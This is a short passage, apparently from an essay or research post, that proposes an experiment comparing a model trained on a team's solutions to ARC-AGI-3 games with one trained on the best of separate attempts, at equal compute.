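The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest a more demanding test. A model that trains on its own verified answers learns nothing from problems it never solves, but a team that solves a game on which 64 separate attempts failed could supply the missing examples. Researchers could train one copy of the model on the team's solutions and another on the best results of separate attempts, using the same total compute for searching and training in each case, and then have each copy play new games alone. If the first copy did better, it would have learned something from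 the team's solutions that it could use on its own.
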